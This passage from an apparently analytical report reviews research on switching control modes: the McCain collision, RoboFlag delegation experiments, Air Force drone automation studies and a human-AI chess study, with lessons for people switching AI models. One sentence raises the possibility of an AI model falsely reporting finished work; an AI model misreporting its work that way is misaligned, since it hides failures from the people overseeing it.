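Physical throttles would have made the McCain's second problem much easier to spot. Schogol (2019), in *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, quotes a Navy spokeswoman saying that anyone on the bridge could see mismatched levers immediately. The levers also have a lock that joins them mechanically, and the Navy kept the touch screens alongside them. However, the levers don't stop steering from moving to the wrong station, which was the McCain's first problem.

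The Navy has been slow to install the physical throttles. It planned to fit the first set in the summer of 2020, and Miller and colleagues reported a plan to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023) reports that crews from two destroyers trained on the new throttles in Philadelphia in November 2022. It also reports that the crew of the USS Fitzgerald trained there in May 2023, before their ship had the new equipment, and expected to use it aboard the following year. The first new destroyer due to have physical throttles, the Ted Stevens, completed its builder's sea trials in 2025, according to ASDNews' *HII Successfully Completes Builder's Sea Trials for Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128)* (2025). It is unclear how many destroyers have them now.

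The Navy has also begun replacing the software. In 2025, the USS Delbert D. Black became the first destroyer to receive a common control system developed for aircraft carriers. In *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, Ell (2025) quotes a trainer who said that the system looked and felt different from what crews were used to. A common system should eventually make it safer for sailors to move between ships. Until every destroyer has it, some sailors will face one more difference between ships, like the air traffic controllers at Prestwick who moved between two systems.

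The McCain's lee helmsman and his supervisor had come from a cruiser with different controls, and neither had received proper training on the destroyer's.

### A near miss with the autopilot

Another Navy ship nearly had an accident because of a simpler mistake. The Naval Safety Command describes a change of watch in which the relieving helmsman assumed that the ship was on autopilot, but it was in hand steering, so nobody was steering it. The ship gradually veered about 40 degrees to the right of its intended track, towards a tug with a tow. The tug was about 1,400 yards away when the navigator noticed. He ordered hard left rudder, and the vessels passed about 800 yards apart.

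The helmsman who took over was wrong about which steering mode the ship was in, even though nobody had changed it. A system that announced only mode changes would have given no alert. People taking over a job therefore need to check the current mode even when it has not changed recently.

The same bulletin describes a ship that left the pier with steering control still at the aft station after a test the day before. When the bridge helm did not respond, the aft helmsman tried to take control. He already had it, so his action sent it back to the bridge. The crew took up to 20 minutes to find the mistake. On another ship, a sailor mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control at the stern without permission. The steering equipment worked in both cases, as it had on the McCain.

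### What the rest of the team has to know

An operator working alone has only one mental model to update after switching modes. The McCain had 14 people on the bridge and others at the stern. Transferring steering control changed what the helmsman's wheel did, what the lee helmsman was responsible for, and how the captain should have interpreted a report of lost steering. None of them knew about the transfer, so one accidental action made several people's beliefs wrong.

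More people on the bridge might have improved the chance of catching the error, but only if they were watching different things. The NTSB found that nobody was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out the order to slow down. Most of the team was trying to fix the steering while the throttles were making the turn worse.

People on nearby ships also needed to know, but the McCain was not broadcasting its position on the system merchant ships use to identify one another, and its crew did not warn them by radio. The McCain's crew did switch on two red lights that mean a vessel cannot manoeuvre properly. The tanker's captain remembered seeing the lights but assumed that a naval ship would be fast enough to pass safely ahead of him.

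Merchant sailors learn a short drill for leaving autopilot. MMA's *Change-over from automatic pilot to hand steering and vice versa*, a maritime academy's training standard, requires the helmsman to repeat the order, switch, test that the new mode responds and then say, "She's in hand steering." The test confirms that the switch has worked, and the announcement lets everyone else know. On the McCain, a similar drill might have revealed that the throttles were unlinked before anyone used them to slow the ship. It would have helped less with the steering, because nobody knew they were transferring control of it.

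A team that shares an AI model has a similar problem. If one engineer switches the team's coding agent to a model that pauses for approval less often, a colleague who was at lunch may still expect it to pause. A notice of the switch should therefore remain visible to the colleague even after the engineer has dismissed it.

### When help arrives too late

The captain was right that one inexperienced sailor should not steer and control the speed alone in the Singapore Strait. After the accident, the Navy ordered every destroyer with this system to split the two jobs whenever the system was in use. His mistake was to change the controls so close to other ships, which the NTSB concluded had increased the risk of an accident. The tanker was less than 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) away when the helmsman reported the loss of steering.

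A switch meant to reduce workload usually increases it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transfer gives a crew two minutes of extra work, then saves them 15 seconds of work every minute afterward. They need eight minutes to make up for the extra work. If the hardest part of the passage comes within those eight minutes, the transfer makes it harder, even if nothing goes wrong. Air Force researchers have measured workload in experiments, but nobody measured the McCain crew's that morning. Still, the transfer plainly gave them more to do at a bad time.

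The Navy uses a larger, more specialised team in narrow waters, and the captain's officers had earlier advised him to bring it in before the ship reached the strait. He scheduled it for 6:00 so that the crew could sleep longer. Lack of sleep was a real concern, since the people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, but the delay meant that the crew split the jobs in heavy traffic without the specialists.

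Even at 5:19, he might have done better to change the helmsman instead of the controls. The regular helmsman was still there and could have gone back to the wheel. He was very tired, and changing helmsmen has its own risks, as the autopilot near miss shows, but it would not have moved the steering or unlinked the throttles. Similarly, an engineer who is struggling with an AI agent shortly before a deadline may get help sooner by asking a colleague to check the agent's work than by switching to a better model whose behavior neither of them knows.

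## The RoboFlag experiments on letting operators choose

Accident reports cover switches that ended in a crash, not those that went well, so they can't show whether a choice of controls helps on average. To find out, researchers have to compare how people do the same job with and without the choice. The best-known experiments of this kind used RoboFlag, a game in which one person directs a team of simulated robots in capture the flag. They remain the strongest evidence that letting operators choose improves control, although the choice was much easier than one between AI models.

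### Directing robots by calling plays

Christopher Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, of George Mason University, thought people should direct machines much as a manager directs staff, an approach they called delegation. A manager can hand over a whole project or one small step, and can give detailed orders or just name the goal. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), they argue that delegation works only if the person and the machine share a model of how the job breaks down into tasks and subtasks.

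Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) describe Playbook, an interface based on this idea, in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. They compare the operator to a quarterback, who calls a named play and leaves teammates to work out the details. In their example, a ground attack consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out, with an optional step to suppress air defences. The operator can call the whole play or specify parts of it. A planning program then checks whether the instructions are feasible and fills in whatever the operator left open.

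The operator can also take over the details. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly", which sends an aircraft to photograph a target. The operator can let the software pick the aircraft and the route, or steer by waypoints, sending the aircraft from one point on the map to the next. The operator can switch between the two methods at will.

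Miller treats authority as a separate choice that can differ from one subtask to the next. The software might act freely, act unless the operator overrides it, or wait for approval. For example, an AI agent might need approval to delete files but have full authority over everything else.

### The three experiments of 2005

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook. Participants supervised up to eight robots and tried to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. They controlled their robots with automated plays, manual waypoints or both.

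In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints as they saw fit, but they rated their workload slightly higher.

The researchers attributed this result to the brittleness of the plays, which worked only in the situations their designers had planned for. For instance, a patrolling robot might keep to its route while an opponent slipped past. Participants with both kinds of control could let a play run while it worked and override it when it failed. Those with only plays could not correct these failures, and those with only waypoints had to do everything by hand.

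If this is right, participants benefited from switching back and forth between two methods with different weaknesses. They did not have to find the best method at the start, but they had to notice when a play was failing, which is fairly easy when the robots are moving on a screen.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes them in detail. The three available plays were circling in defence, circling in attack and patrolling the border. A "superplay" gave several robots a joint strategy of attack, defence or a mixture of the two.

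| Commands available | Robots commanded at once | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | One | Restricted |
| Plays | One | Restricted |
| Waypoints | All | Restricted |
| Superplays | All | Restricted |
| Waypoints | As many as the operator chose | Flexible |
| Plays | As many as the operator chose | Flexible |
| Superplays | As many as the operator chose | Flexible |
| All three kinds | As many as the operator chose | Flexible |

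Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots. With eight robots, the advantage disappeared.

Only the interface in the last row let participants choose between manual and automated control. The other three flexible interfaces let them choose only how many robots to command together. The third experiment is therefore mostly evidence about grouping robots, and the second is better evidence for letting an operator change modes.

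### Why the benefit disappeared with eight robots

Participants rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four. They also rated it higher when they had only waypoints than when they had plays, so the automation did save them effort. The researchers suspected that the effort of choosing had cancelled out the benefit of having a choice.

Furukawa, who took part in the study, tested this suspicion with a computer model of an operator. He ran 1,000 simulated minutes of play for each interface and team size. The fully flexible interface produced a high workload, especially with eight robots, and the overall pattern was close to the participants' ratings.

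This support is weaker than it sounds, because Furukawa assumed that an operator would have to step in about twice as often with eight robots and would take longer to decide when there were more options. A higher workload was almost bound to follow. He also improved the fit for two interfaces by changing an assumption after seeing the first results. The model shows that the explanation is coherent but cannot confirm it. The explanation does fit the behaviour of the airline pilots who coped with too many autopilot modes by using one familiar mode for nearly everything.

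Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, call the RoboFlag evidence "preliminary" and say that much more work is needed to learn whether the benefits hold under high workload and stress. They also say that software that switches by itself is harder to predict, but that operators have more to do when they control the switching.

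The RoboFlag experiments do not show which side of that trade-off is better, because they compared operator choice with fixed interfaces and not with software that made the choice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also report a simulation in which software switched on automatic target recognition when an operator was noticing fewer than half of the changes on a map. These operators went on to notice more changes than operators who got the same help regardless of how they were doing. Operators in that simulation could not switch the help on themselves, so it did not compare operator choice with software choice either.

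### How long a change of strategy takes

Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) measured the negative effect of switching more directly. Twelve people used five interfaces to direct teams of four, six or eight robots against six opponents. Each person played 75 trials, or five for each combination of interface and team size if the trials were evenly spread.

Their results support operator choice less strongly than the 2005 results did. Participants were slower with only automated control than with only manual control. Full flexibility brought only a marginally significant gain, meaning that chance was a somewhat likelier explanation than researchers normally accept. An experiment with 12 people can easily miss a modest benefit, so these results do not contradict the earlier finding, but they add little support for it.

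The slowness of automated control also suggests caution about the 2005 results. If plays alone were worse than steering by hand, choice helped partly by letting operators avoid bad automation. Users choosing among several good AI models would have less to avoid, so they could benefit less than the RoboFlag operators did, even if they choose well.

The researchers measured the switch cost as the extra time participants took when they changed strategy instead of repeating the previous one. In the paper's sample timings, switches average about 2.3 seconds and repeats about 1.0, a switch cost of about 1.3 seconds. The switch cost was smaller with the flexible interface than with the one that offered only automated control. In a later capture-the-flag experiment, switching also took longer at a higher level of automation, but the switch cost did not rise when participants supervised eight robots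 instead of four.

Participants with eight robots probably lost the benefit of flexibility because they had more decisions to make, each taking a little time or effort. Slower switching is a less likely explanation if, as that last result suggests, each switch takes about the same time however large the team is.

The 1.3 seconds should not be used as an estimate for switching between AI models, because participants were switching between attack and defence, not between control modes or programs. They kept the same robots and screen, and every command kept its meaning. Someone who changes AI models may have to restate the instructions, check which files carried over, and read the first few replies more carefully. If that takes two minutes, the delay is about 90 times as long.

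The 1.3-second figure also measures only c in the formula from the start of the report. It excludes the expected loss from mode errors, e·L, on which Air Force experiments with mixed levels of automation provide more direct evidence.

### When chess players change roles

A recent chess experiment more closely resembles working with an unfamiliar AI model. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 members of a chess club play a full game with an AI partner. On every turn, one partner chose the type of piece to move and the other chose the move. The human decided who did which. The AI partner was Maia, a chess program trained to imitate human players, including their mistakes, and set to the level of an intermediate club player. The researchers did not tell the participants which program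 it was or how strong.

Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves, and the moves that followed a switch were worse. A stronger chess program scored each move by how much it damaged the player's position. The average loss was 79 hundredths of a pawn on turns with a switch and 60 on turns without one. After allowing for differences between players, Nargund and colleagues estimated that the loss was 28.8 per cent higher on turns with a switch.

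Switching may not have caused the worse moves. Players looked more widely over the board before a switch, which suggests that they were unsure what to do, and an unsure player may well move badly in either role. However, positions before switches did not differ reliably on a measure of how critical they were, which counts somewhat against the idea that players simply switched in harder positions. A position can still be hard for a beginner without being critical by that measure. To test whether switching itself leads to worse moves, researchers would have to make players switch on randomly chosen turns.

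The researchers recorded one sample for every second a player spent thinking before choosing a role. Dividing the published sample counts by the number of turns gives an average of roughly 6.8 seconds before a switch and 5.7 before staying in the same role. The difference of about a second is close to the RoboFlag figure, although the extra time may reflect doubt about the position as much as the effort of switching.

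In interviews, some players said they let the AI pick the piece when they faced too many options. Others said they picked it themselves so that the AI could not put a valuable piece at risk. Under time pressure, one player stopped picking pieces because predicting the AI's move required "double thinking", while another picked them because the AI would then move quickly.

Their beliefs about the AI were less reliable. Maia played at the same level throughout, yet one player became convinced that it was deliberately getting worse. Another attributed a change of strategy to one early move that lost a knight. Before the game, most players had a clear rule for choosing roles. Thirteen of the 21 preferred to pick the piece when their partner was weaker or about equal, and 14 preferred to choose the move when their partner was stronger. But they couldn't apply this rule properly without knowing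 how strong the AI was. Similarly, users of AI models often have a reasonable rule for choosing a model but too little information to apply it.

### Predicting the moment of a switch

Nargund and colleagues also trained a program that used a player's eye movements and earlier choices, along with the state of the game, to predict when the player would switch. They hope a system could use such predictions to time its offers of help.

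An early version of the study, with eight participants and just over 400 decisions, reported an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines the share of predicted switches that happened with the share of actual switches that the program predicted, and a perfect score is 1. The current version, with 21 players, reports 0.53. The scores are not strictly comparable, because F1 depends partly on how common switches are in the data, but the drop is a good reason not to rely on the smaller study.

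The trained program's score of 0.53 is lower than the 0.56 a program would get by predicting a switch every time, given that about 39 per cent of the samples came from turns on which the player switched. The trained program still reached a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and ranked likely switches better than chance. Most of that improvement over chance came from the position on the board. With only eye movements and timing, its ranking was barely better than chance.

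The predictor was wrong about half the times it predicted a switch. If a chat service used a predictor this accurate to decide when to ask "Would you like to change models?", about half of its prompts would interrupt people who didn't want to switch. A button that users can press at any time would be less annoying and wouldn't require a camera.

### What carries over to AI models

Small student samples are an obvious weakness of the RoboFlag work. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, write in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007) that it had only "partially validated" delegation on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic military scenarios before anyone used delegation in designing battlefield systems. Reliance on students is common in this field. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only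 four of the 18 studies in one meta-analysis of automation included non-students, and they doubt that results from students apply to complex work.

When applying these experiments to AI models, though, the use of students may be less of a problem than the use of plays. A student choosing between two ways to control a robot may be a fair stand-in for an office worker choosing between two chatbots. But a play called "patrol border" is named for what it does, and a participant can learn its weaknesses in a few rounds, whereas an AI model's name doesn't describe what it does and its weaknesses may not appear for weeks.

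In Miller and colleagues' 2002 Playbook design, good delegation requires a supervisor who knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, and instructions that both understand in the same way. RoboFlag met these conditions fairly well. Someone who has just switched to an unfamiliar AI model may not know what it can and cannot do, and the model may interpret their instructions differently than they intended.

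Subordinates have to understand many rules and priorities that are never stated, which Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls a "backplane". For example, a football captain does not have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents. Miller warns that delegation is "not a panacea", because combining explicit instructions with unstated assumptions can produce unexpected results. Those assumptions may also change each time the user switches AI models.

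Miller also assumed that machines, "to date at least", never try to mislead a supervisor about whether they are following instructions. That assumption was safe for RoboFlag's plays, but an operator using an AI model would need a way to check it, because a false report of finished work would hide the failure that should prompt a switch.

The RoboFlag results are therefore fairly good evidence for letting people decide how much to hand over to a system they already know. For example, a programmer might let a coding agent carry out a whole change, restrict it to one file, or take over and edit the file by hand. The results are much weaker evidence for letting the same programmer choose among five models.

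Having a choice helped in RoboFlag because waypoints worked in situations where the plays failed. A menu of AI models may not offer the same benefit. Two models trained on similar data may fail on the same problem, and switching between them would then only waste time. A user who can also do the work by hand has a fallback that fails in different ways, so designers should not remove manual control just because users can always try another model.

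Some of the chess players tested an unfamiliar AI partner by choosing a role on turns where the right move was obvious, to see whether the AI would find it. Nargund and colleagues suggest that systems should give people low-stakes opportunities to do this. A user who changes models could likewise start with a small task whose answer they already know.

A test like this catches frequent mistakes much better than rare ones. If a new model skips a step in 9 per cent of runs and the user tries it ten times, there is a 39 per cent chance that it will complete every step in all ten runs and look reliable.

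## Air Force experiments on mixed levels of automation

RoboFlag players had one main job, but someone supervising several real drones has many, and software can automate some of them more than others. From 2008 to 2013, the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a simulator to study what happens when the level of automation changes or differs between tasks. People did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers attributed the difference to mode errors, but their evidence for this is indirect.

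### The simulator and its linked tasks

The Air Force wanted one operator to supervise several drones from a single workstation. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the early design of a simulator with several levels of automation for each of four tasks: allocating work to drones, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarise the experiments in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. In the first, participants re-routed one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking the advice of an imperfect aid. Someone who rereads everything a new AI model writes may lose time in the same way.

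In later experiments, participants did two linked tasks. When a request for new images arrived, they first allocated the work among the drones and then re-routed the drones to carry it out. Participants made more of the selections themselves at the low level of automation, while the software did many of the steps at the high level. They did both tasks several times in each mission, alongside other work such as analysing images. The experimenters also varied how reliable the routing software was.

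### Similar levels against mixed levels

Two tasks at two levels give four combinations. The invented times below show how long allocation might take in each.

| | Re-routing at the low level | Re-routing at the high level |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation at the low level | 40 seconds (similar) | 46 seconds (mixed) |
| Allocation at the high level | 26 seconds (mixed) | 20 seconds (similar) |

Allocation takes 30 seconds on average when the tasks have similar levels of automation and 36 seconds when the levels are mixed. The amount of automation cannot explain the difference, because each average includes one low and one high setting for each task.

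If re-routing follows the same pattern, the two tasks together would take 80 seconds with both at the low level of automation, 72 with mixed levels and 40 with both at the high level. Raising one task to the high level would save only 8 seconds, while raising both would save 40. Mixed levels can therefore be better than low automation and still lose much of the benefit of high automation.

The laboratory found that participants completed both the allocation and re-routing tasks faster, on average, when the levels of automation were similar. The result for allocation is a little surprising because allocation came first in each pair, so the level of re-routing could have affected it only through what participants expected to do next or through habits from the previous round.

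Participants in that experiment reported fairly low workload, so the laboratory repeated it with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Similar levels of automation again led to better performance on several tasks. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the reliability of both aids and had participants inspect each route on the map instead of just confirming its settings. This experiment also showed that the level of automation on one task could affect performance on others.

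These experiments all used the same simulator. Ruff and Calhoun report the direction of the effects but not their size, so a designer cannot tell from their summary whether mixing levels slows an operator by half a second or half a minute.

The results also give little support for setting everything to a high level of automation. In the busier experiment, some participants at the high level missed a routing error after a run of correct routes. The software's reliability mattered less at the low level, where participants were more involved in the work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes an earlier meta-analysis, which found that more automation reduces workload and improves routine performance but worsens situation awareness and recovery when the automation fails.

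### Did anyone measure mode awareness?

A participant who has just watched the software allocate the drones might wait for it to finish the routes too. One who has just allocated them by hand might redo routing steps the software has already done. Both would be mode errors, which would be less likely if the two tasks ran at the same level of automation.

Ruff and Calhoun call the results of the busier experiment "further evidence of mode errors". But they infer this from performance, reasoning that people did better when the automation levels were similar because they were more aware of the active mode. They don't describe testing whether participants could say which level was active.

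Slower work is weak evidence of a mode error. A participant who checks the level of automation before every action will be slow despite having excellent mode awareness. Another may know the level and still need a moment to change from choosing routes to checking them, a delay known as a switch cost.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by counting actions that were wrong at the active level but would have been right at the other. They could also have interrupted the mission to ask participants whether re-routing was on high. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured situation awareness this way, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a ground vehicle had needed re-routing.

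The right remedy depends on the correct explanation. A clear label helps only people who are wrong about the level of automation, while people who know the level but are slow to change methods need practice or fewer changes. Matching the levels would help both groups. Mode errors probably explain some of the laboratory's results, but the published summary doesn't include enough information to estimate how much they contributed.

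### When software changes the level

The laboratory also studied adaptive automation. Parasuraman and colleagues list five kinds of trigger for it: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, predictions from a model of the operator, and combinations of these. Event triggers are simple, but designers have to anticipate the events, and the triggers don't depend on how well the operator is coping. In their experiment, described earlier, help triggered by poor performance also reduced workload more than constant help did.

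The Air Force simulator also used performance to adjust the level of automation. The software tracked how participants did on five types of task and changed the level for one of them, image analysis. Participants did better on image analysis and on other tasks with the adaptive version than with a fixed level. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload.

However, the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Participants at a high level of automation were already doing well with its help, which made it harder to meet the threshold for returning work to them. The software therefore tended to keep them at levels where people are more likely to become complacent. The researchers then made it easier for the software to lower the level than to raise it. Participants spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster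 and more accurately than with a fixed level.

Any change in the level of automation might have kept people alert, whatever prompted it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 people in two groups. The level changed according to their performance in one group, and after set periods in the other, at a rate taken from an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

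This does not show that timed changes are just as good as performance-based ones. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had 12 people. If performance-based changes were really better by 0.35 standard deviations, a moderate benefit, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about one time in eight.

The automation level also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in how often it changed as well as why. The researchers recommended a yoked design, in which one participant's performance would determine when the level changed and a paired participant would get the same changes at the same times. Any remaining difference would then come from whether the changes suited the person who received them.

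Crystal Miller's Air Force thesis, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (2013), used the same simulator and came closer to measuring what operators expected. It compared a trigger that gave more weight to important tasks with one that treated all tasks equally. Overall performance did not differ significantly, but participants with the weighted trigger were significantly less surprised by what the automation did. They also tended to say that the changes in automation level matched how well they were doing.

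An operator may know the current level of automation and still be surprised that it changed, so surprise is not the same as poor mode awareness. Measures of surprise are still useful evidence that an operator's expectations can improve while their score stays the same. The reverse may also happen, so performance alone is a poor guide to mode awareness.

### When the operator changes the level

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared adaptive with adaptable automation in an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise. Each participant did some trials in which software set the level of automation for image analysis according to performance, and others in which they could change the level themselves at any time.

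Participants were slightly better at detecting changes, a separate task, when they controlled the level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding how much to delegate kept them more involved and alert. But participants took slightly longer to analyse images, which fits the idea that managing the level was extra work. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025), Kidwell and colleagues concluded that operator choice can increase confidence and attention but also workload. Kidwell and colleagues thought automatic changes might therefore produce better overall performance.

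Two of the levels that participants could choose show how a mode error might occur. At the medium level, the software waited for the participant's consent before acting. At the highest level, it acted unless the participant vetoed its recommendation. A participant who was at the highest level but thought they were at the medium level could therefore accept a wrong answer by doing nothing while they were still thinking about it.

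Someone who is used to an AI agent that waits for approval runs the same risk when they switch to one that sends an email unless they object within ten seconds.

Later work at the laboratory gave operators a wider choice, from flying by hand to calling RoboFlag-style plays by voice. Nineteen drone operators tried or watched demonstrations of the idea and rated it promising. Their ratings were opinions of a prototype, and a later usability test found that it needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

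One intermediate method let the operator use the stick and throttle to draw a drone's future path, which appeared on the map as a bendable line called a "noodle". Drawing a path usually took less than a minute. The researchers estimated that this would require 90 per cent less attention than flying the path by hand. That estimate is probably too high, since an operator would still have to check on the drone while it flew.

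### What later comparisons add

Calhoun, who worked on most of the laboratory's experiments, later argued for giving operators control. According to Berretta and colleagues, her 2022 review found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. She called for more experiments on adaptable systems with efficient interfaces. Because there are so few studies of operator choice, her change of emphasis is partly a judgement about what researchers should try next.

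Berretta and colleagues had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot whose speed was fixed, adjusted automatically when the person came close, or changed when the person pressed a button. Participants with the self-adjusting robot worked fastest and reported feeling more absorbed in the task. Those with the buttons reported more autonomy but also greater demands. The researchers concluded that neither of these two arrangements was consistently better.

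Expecting the wrong speed from the robot is also a milder problem than being wrong about who is steering a ship. The experiment therefore supports Kidwell and colleagues on the extra demands of choosing but provides little evidence about mode errors.

*Teaming with Technology*, the 2025 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, pools 35 studies and reports average improvements of about 0.50 standard deviations in workload, 0.35 in performance and 0.30 in safety. These figures look rough because all three 95 per cent confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side. Triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, and those based on performance the smallest and least consistent.

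The meta-analysis does not show whether the user or the system should change the level of automation, because it counts both automatic switching and switching by the user as adaptive. It cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level themselves. In some of this work, switching based on performance increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. One likely reason is that people dislike having a machine take over just after they have made a mistake.

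State-based triggers have a different weakness. A 2026 review, *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that a good measurement does not necessarily identify a person's psychological state, predict harm or justify stepping in. For example, a raised heart rate may mean that an operator is overloaded or has just climbed the stairs. Designers would need separate evidence that changing the level of automation at that moment helps.

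### Who benefits from choosing

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, tested whether the benefits of choosing depend on attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. They gave 303 students a questionnaire and recruited those who scored in the top or bottom quarter. Participants had to tell lines shown briefly on a screen from lines shown for longer, and short tones from slightly longer ones. A machine that was right 90 per cent of the time helped them.

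In one experiment, 36 people chose among four levels of automation and could change whenever they liked. In another, 32 people worked at a level the researchers assigned. Those with assigned levels did better. Thropp and colleagues suggest that the choosers may have been distracted by managing the levels, failed to notice that they needed help, or preferred a way of working that was not the most effective.

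But this comparison is between two experiments and is less fair than it looks. The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), a score that is zero when people are guessing and rises as they distinguish targets better.

| Group | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Choosers, averaging the visual and auditory tasks | 1.65 |
| Assigned to answer first and then see the machine's answer | 1.77 |
| Assigned to accept or veto the machine's answer | 2.27 |

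Most of the apparent advantage of assigned levels comes from the people who only had to veto wrong answers. People who chose their own level gave some answers before seeing the machine's, and those answers lower their average. The evidence that one level was better is therefore stronger than the evidence that having a choice was harmful.

A machine that correctly classifies 90 per cent of targets and 90 per cent of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.56. On this task, the people who could veto it therefore did worse, on average, than if they had left it alone, though they could not easily have known that. A user choosing between AI models may likewise keep correcting the better one.

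The evidence on attentional control is mixed. In the initial questionnaire, low scorers wanted the computer to do 67.5 per cent of a hypothetical task and high scorers 61.5 per cent, a small but significant difference. When participants actually chose levels of automation, the groups differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Low scorers relied heavily on the computer in the visual tasks, where they spent 57 per cent of their time at the veto level and 8 per cent working without help.

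Low scorers were also less biased towards answering "target" or "non-target" when they could choose. Thropp and colleagues speculate that choice may help them more in this respect, but warn that people may want more or less control than they need.

Both groups avoided the option that made the participant answer first on the left side of the screen or in the left earphone, while the machine answered first on the right. The researchers think people may have disliked the effort of working out a strategy for this mixture of two levels within one task. This fits the Air Force results, but avoiding an option does not show that people would have performed badly with it.

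Personality is a less promising guide. Kidwell and colleagues found that very extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, while less extraverted ones chose the level that required consent. An earlier Air Force experiment linked several personality traits to performance, but it had only 12 participants. With so few people, a correlation has to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant, and researchers who test many correlations will find some that large by chance.

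Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, found that temporary states such as distress predicted performance, while personality traits did not. A manager deciding whether to give someone a more independent AI agent should pay more attention to whether the person is tired or upset than to whether they are outgoing.

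### Choice without fine-grained switching

Operator choice and fine-grained switching are easy to confuse because a system that offers more choice usually offers more settings. Kidwell's participants controlled the automation level of one task and knew about each change because they had made it. People can easily miss changes that someone else makes. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people noticed 79 per cent of changes to an icon's position on a military map, but only 37 per cent when a distraction such as a closing window coincided with the change.

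In the mixed-level experiments, the difficulty came from moving between two tasks that worked differently. Letting operators choose each task's level of automation would help them remember the settings but would not make the tasks work alike. It might even make mixed levels more common, because an operator who is struggling with one task may automate only that one.

The number of combinations also grows quickly when each task has its own setting. One setting with three levels gives an operator three configurations to learn, while separate three-level settings for four tasks give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments during a mission could weaken mode awareness enough to cancel the benefits of automation. In the formula from the start of the report, choosing levels may lower e, the chance of a mode error, but a large number of combinations raises it again.

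Mixed levels did not always hurt performance, however. In the adaptive experiments, only the automation level of image analysis changed, so it must sometimes have differed from the level of other tasks, yet performance still improved. This is probably because image analysis was fairly separate from the other tasks, whereas allocation led directly into re-routing. Matching levels may matter most when the result of one task determines what the operator does in the next.

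Ruff and Calhoun leave open how far apart two levels of automation can be before people have trouble, and ask what makes levels equal across different tasks. Software that offers three possible allocations may not be as automated, in practice, as software that offers three possible routes, because a bad route may be harder to spot.

For AI models, this suggests keeping the approval rules the same across linked steps. If a programmer uses one model to plan a change and another to make it, both should require approval before deleting files, or neither should. The same rule matters less for a third model that drafts unrelated emails. A few named configurations, such as "ask before every change" and "ask before deleting", would let the programmer choose the rules without setting them separately for every step.

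The laboratory also tested three ways to switch between the camera views of two drones. One cut to the new view immediately. The others first showed a simulated view from about 12,000 feet above the second drone, then descended to its camera view over several seconds. Despite the delay, the overview helped people decide where to move the camera next. The results also supported letting the operator look around from above and decide when to descend. A new AI model could likewise show an overview of the unfinished job and its own settings, then wait for the user to tell it to start.

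## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

In the Air Force simulator, software changed the level of automation for a few dozen drone operators. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly began using software, called a router, to choose which model responded in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users. At first, users had no easy way to check which model the router had chosen. OpenAI has since removed most of this automatic switching. There is plenty of evidence that people disliked losing a model they knew, but much less about how often a hidden change misled them.

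### What the GPT-5 launch changed

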